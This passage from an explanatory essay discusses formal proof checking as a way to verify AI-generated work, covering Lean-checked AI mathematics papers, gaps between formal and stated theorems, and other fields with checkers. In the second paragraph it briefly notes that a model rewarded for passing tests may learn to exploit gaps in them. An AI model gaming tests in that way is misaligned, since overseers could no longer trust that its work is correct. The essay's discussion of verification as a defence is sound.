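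If most of a model's attempted proofs are invalid, the checker must be extremely reliable. Suppose only 1% of attempts are valid. If the attempts are independent, 500 of them have a 99% chance of including at least one valid proof, and a perfect checker will reject all the invalid ones. Now suppose the checker wrongly accepts 1 in 100 invalid proofs. For every 10,000 attempts, it passes 100 valid proofs and 99 invalid ones, so about half of the proofs the user receives are wrong.

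A program can pass every ordinary software test and still fail on the next input. A model rewarded for passing tests may also learn to exploit gaps in them. Dalrymple argues that a proof kernel is much harder to exploit, since the program has to be correct in every case.

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers written by AI. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel catches this kind of mistake if the code covers the step where it occurs.

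The method may not reach general-purpose AI. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, highlights a passage from Xena's post about the 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960. Its headline Lean theorem is a corollary within the paper, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture itself.

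A reader therefore has to check that the formal statement matches the claim and that the code contains no extra assumptions. The kernel can also be wrong, and Lean has had a kernel bug. These checks still take far less work than checking a long proof line by line. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) reports that mathematicians can now verify their own papers in Lean with the help of a commercial AI model.

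Mathematics also has a version of domain extension. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains the definitions that new proofs build on, and people add to it as they formalise new subjects. If a definition is subtly wrong, every later theorem that uses it will be a correct result about the wrong object. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large formalisation effort but warns that a badly run one would probably do lasting damage.

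### Other fields with a checker

Several other fields have checkers that can reject bad work from an unreliable producer, though each leaves something for people to judge.

| Field | What a checker can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Security software | The code meets its formal specification | Whether the specification covers every attack |
| Translating programs | The new program does the same as the old one | Whether the old one did what its users needed |
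| Hospital staff rotas | Nobody works two shifts at once, and every ward has cover | Whether the list of rules is complete |
| Control of a machine | The machine stays in a safe region, according to a model | Whether the model matches the machine |

Verification has its strongest record in software. In HACMS, a US defence research programme, verified components withstood sustained attacks by security experts on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware, which had to work correctly for the proofs to hold.

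Developers can sometimes convert a neural network into a form that such a checker can verify. *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned what it had learned into ordinary code, and the researchers proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly, including ones absent from the training data. Addition is a toy example, and nobody has done the same for everything that a large language model can do.

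Medical diagnosis has no comparable checker, since doctors may not know whether a diagnosis was right until they see what happens to the patient. A hospital that uses one general model for both its rotas and its diagnoses could have a checker approve the rotas automatically, but it would still need clinical trials and a doctor's review for the diagnoses.
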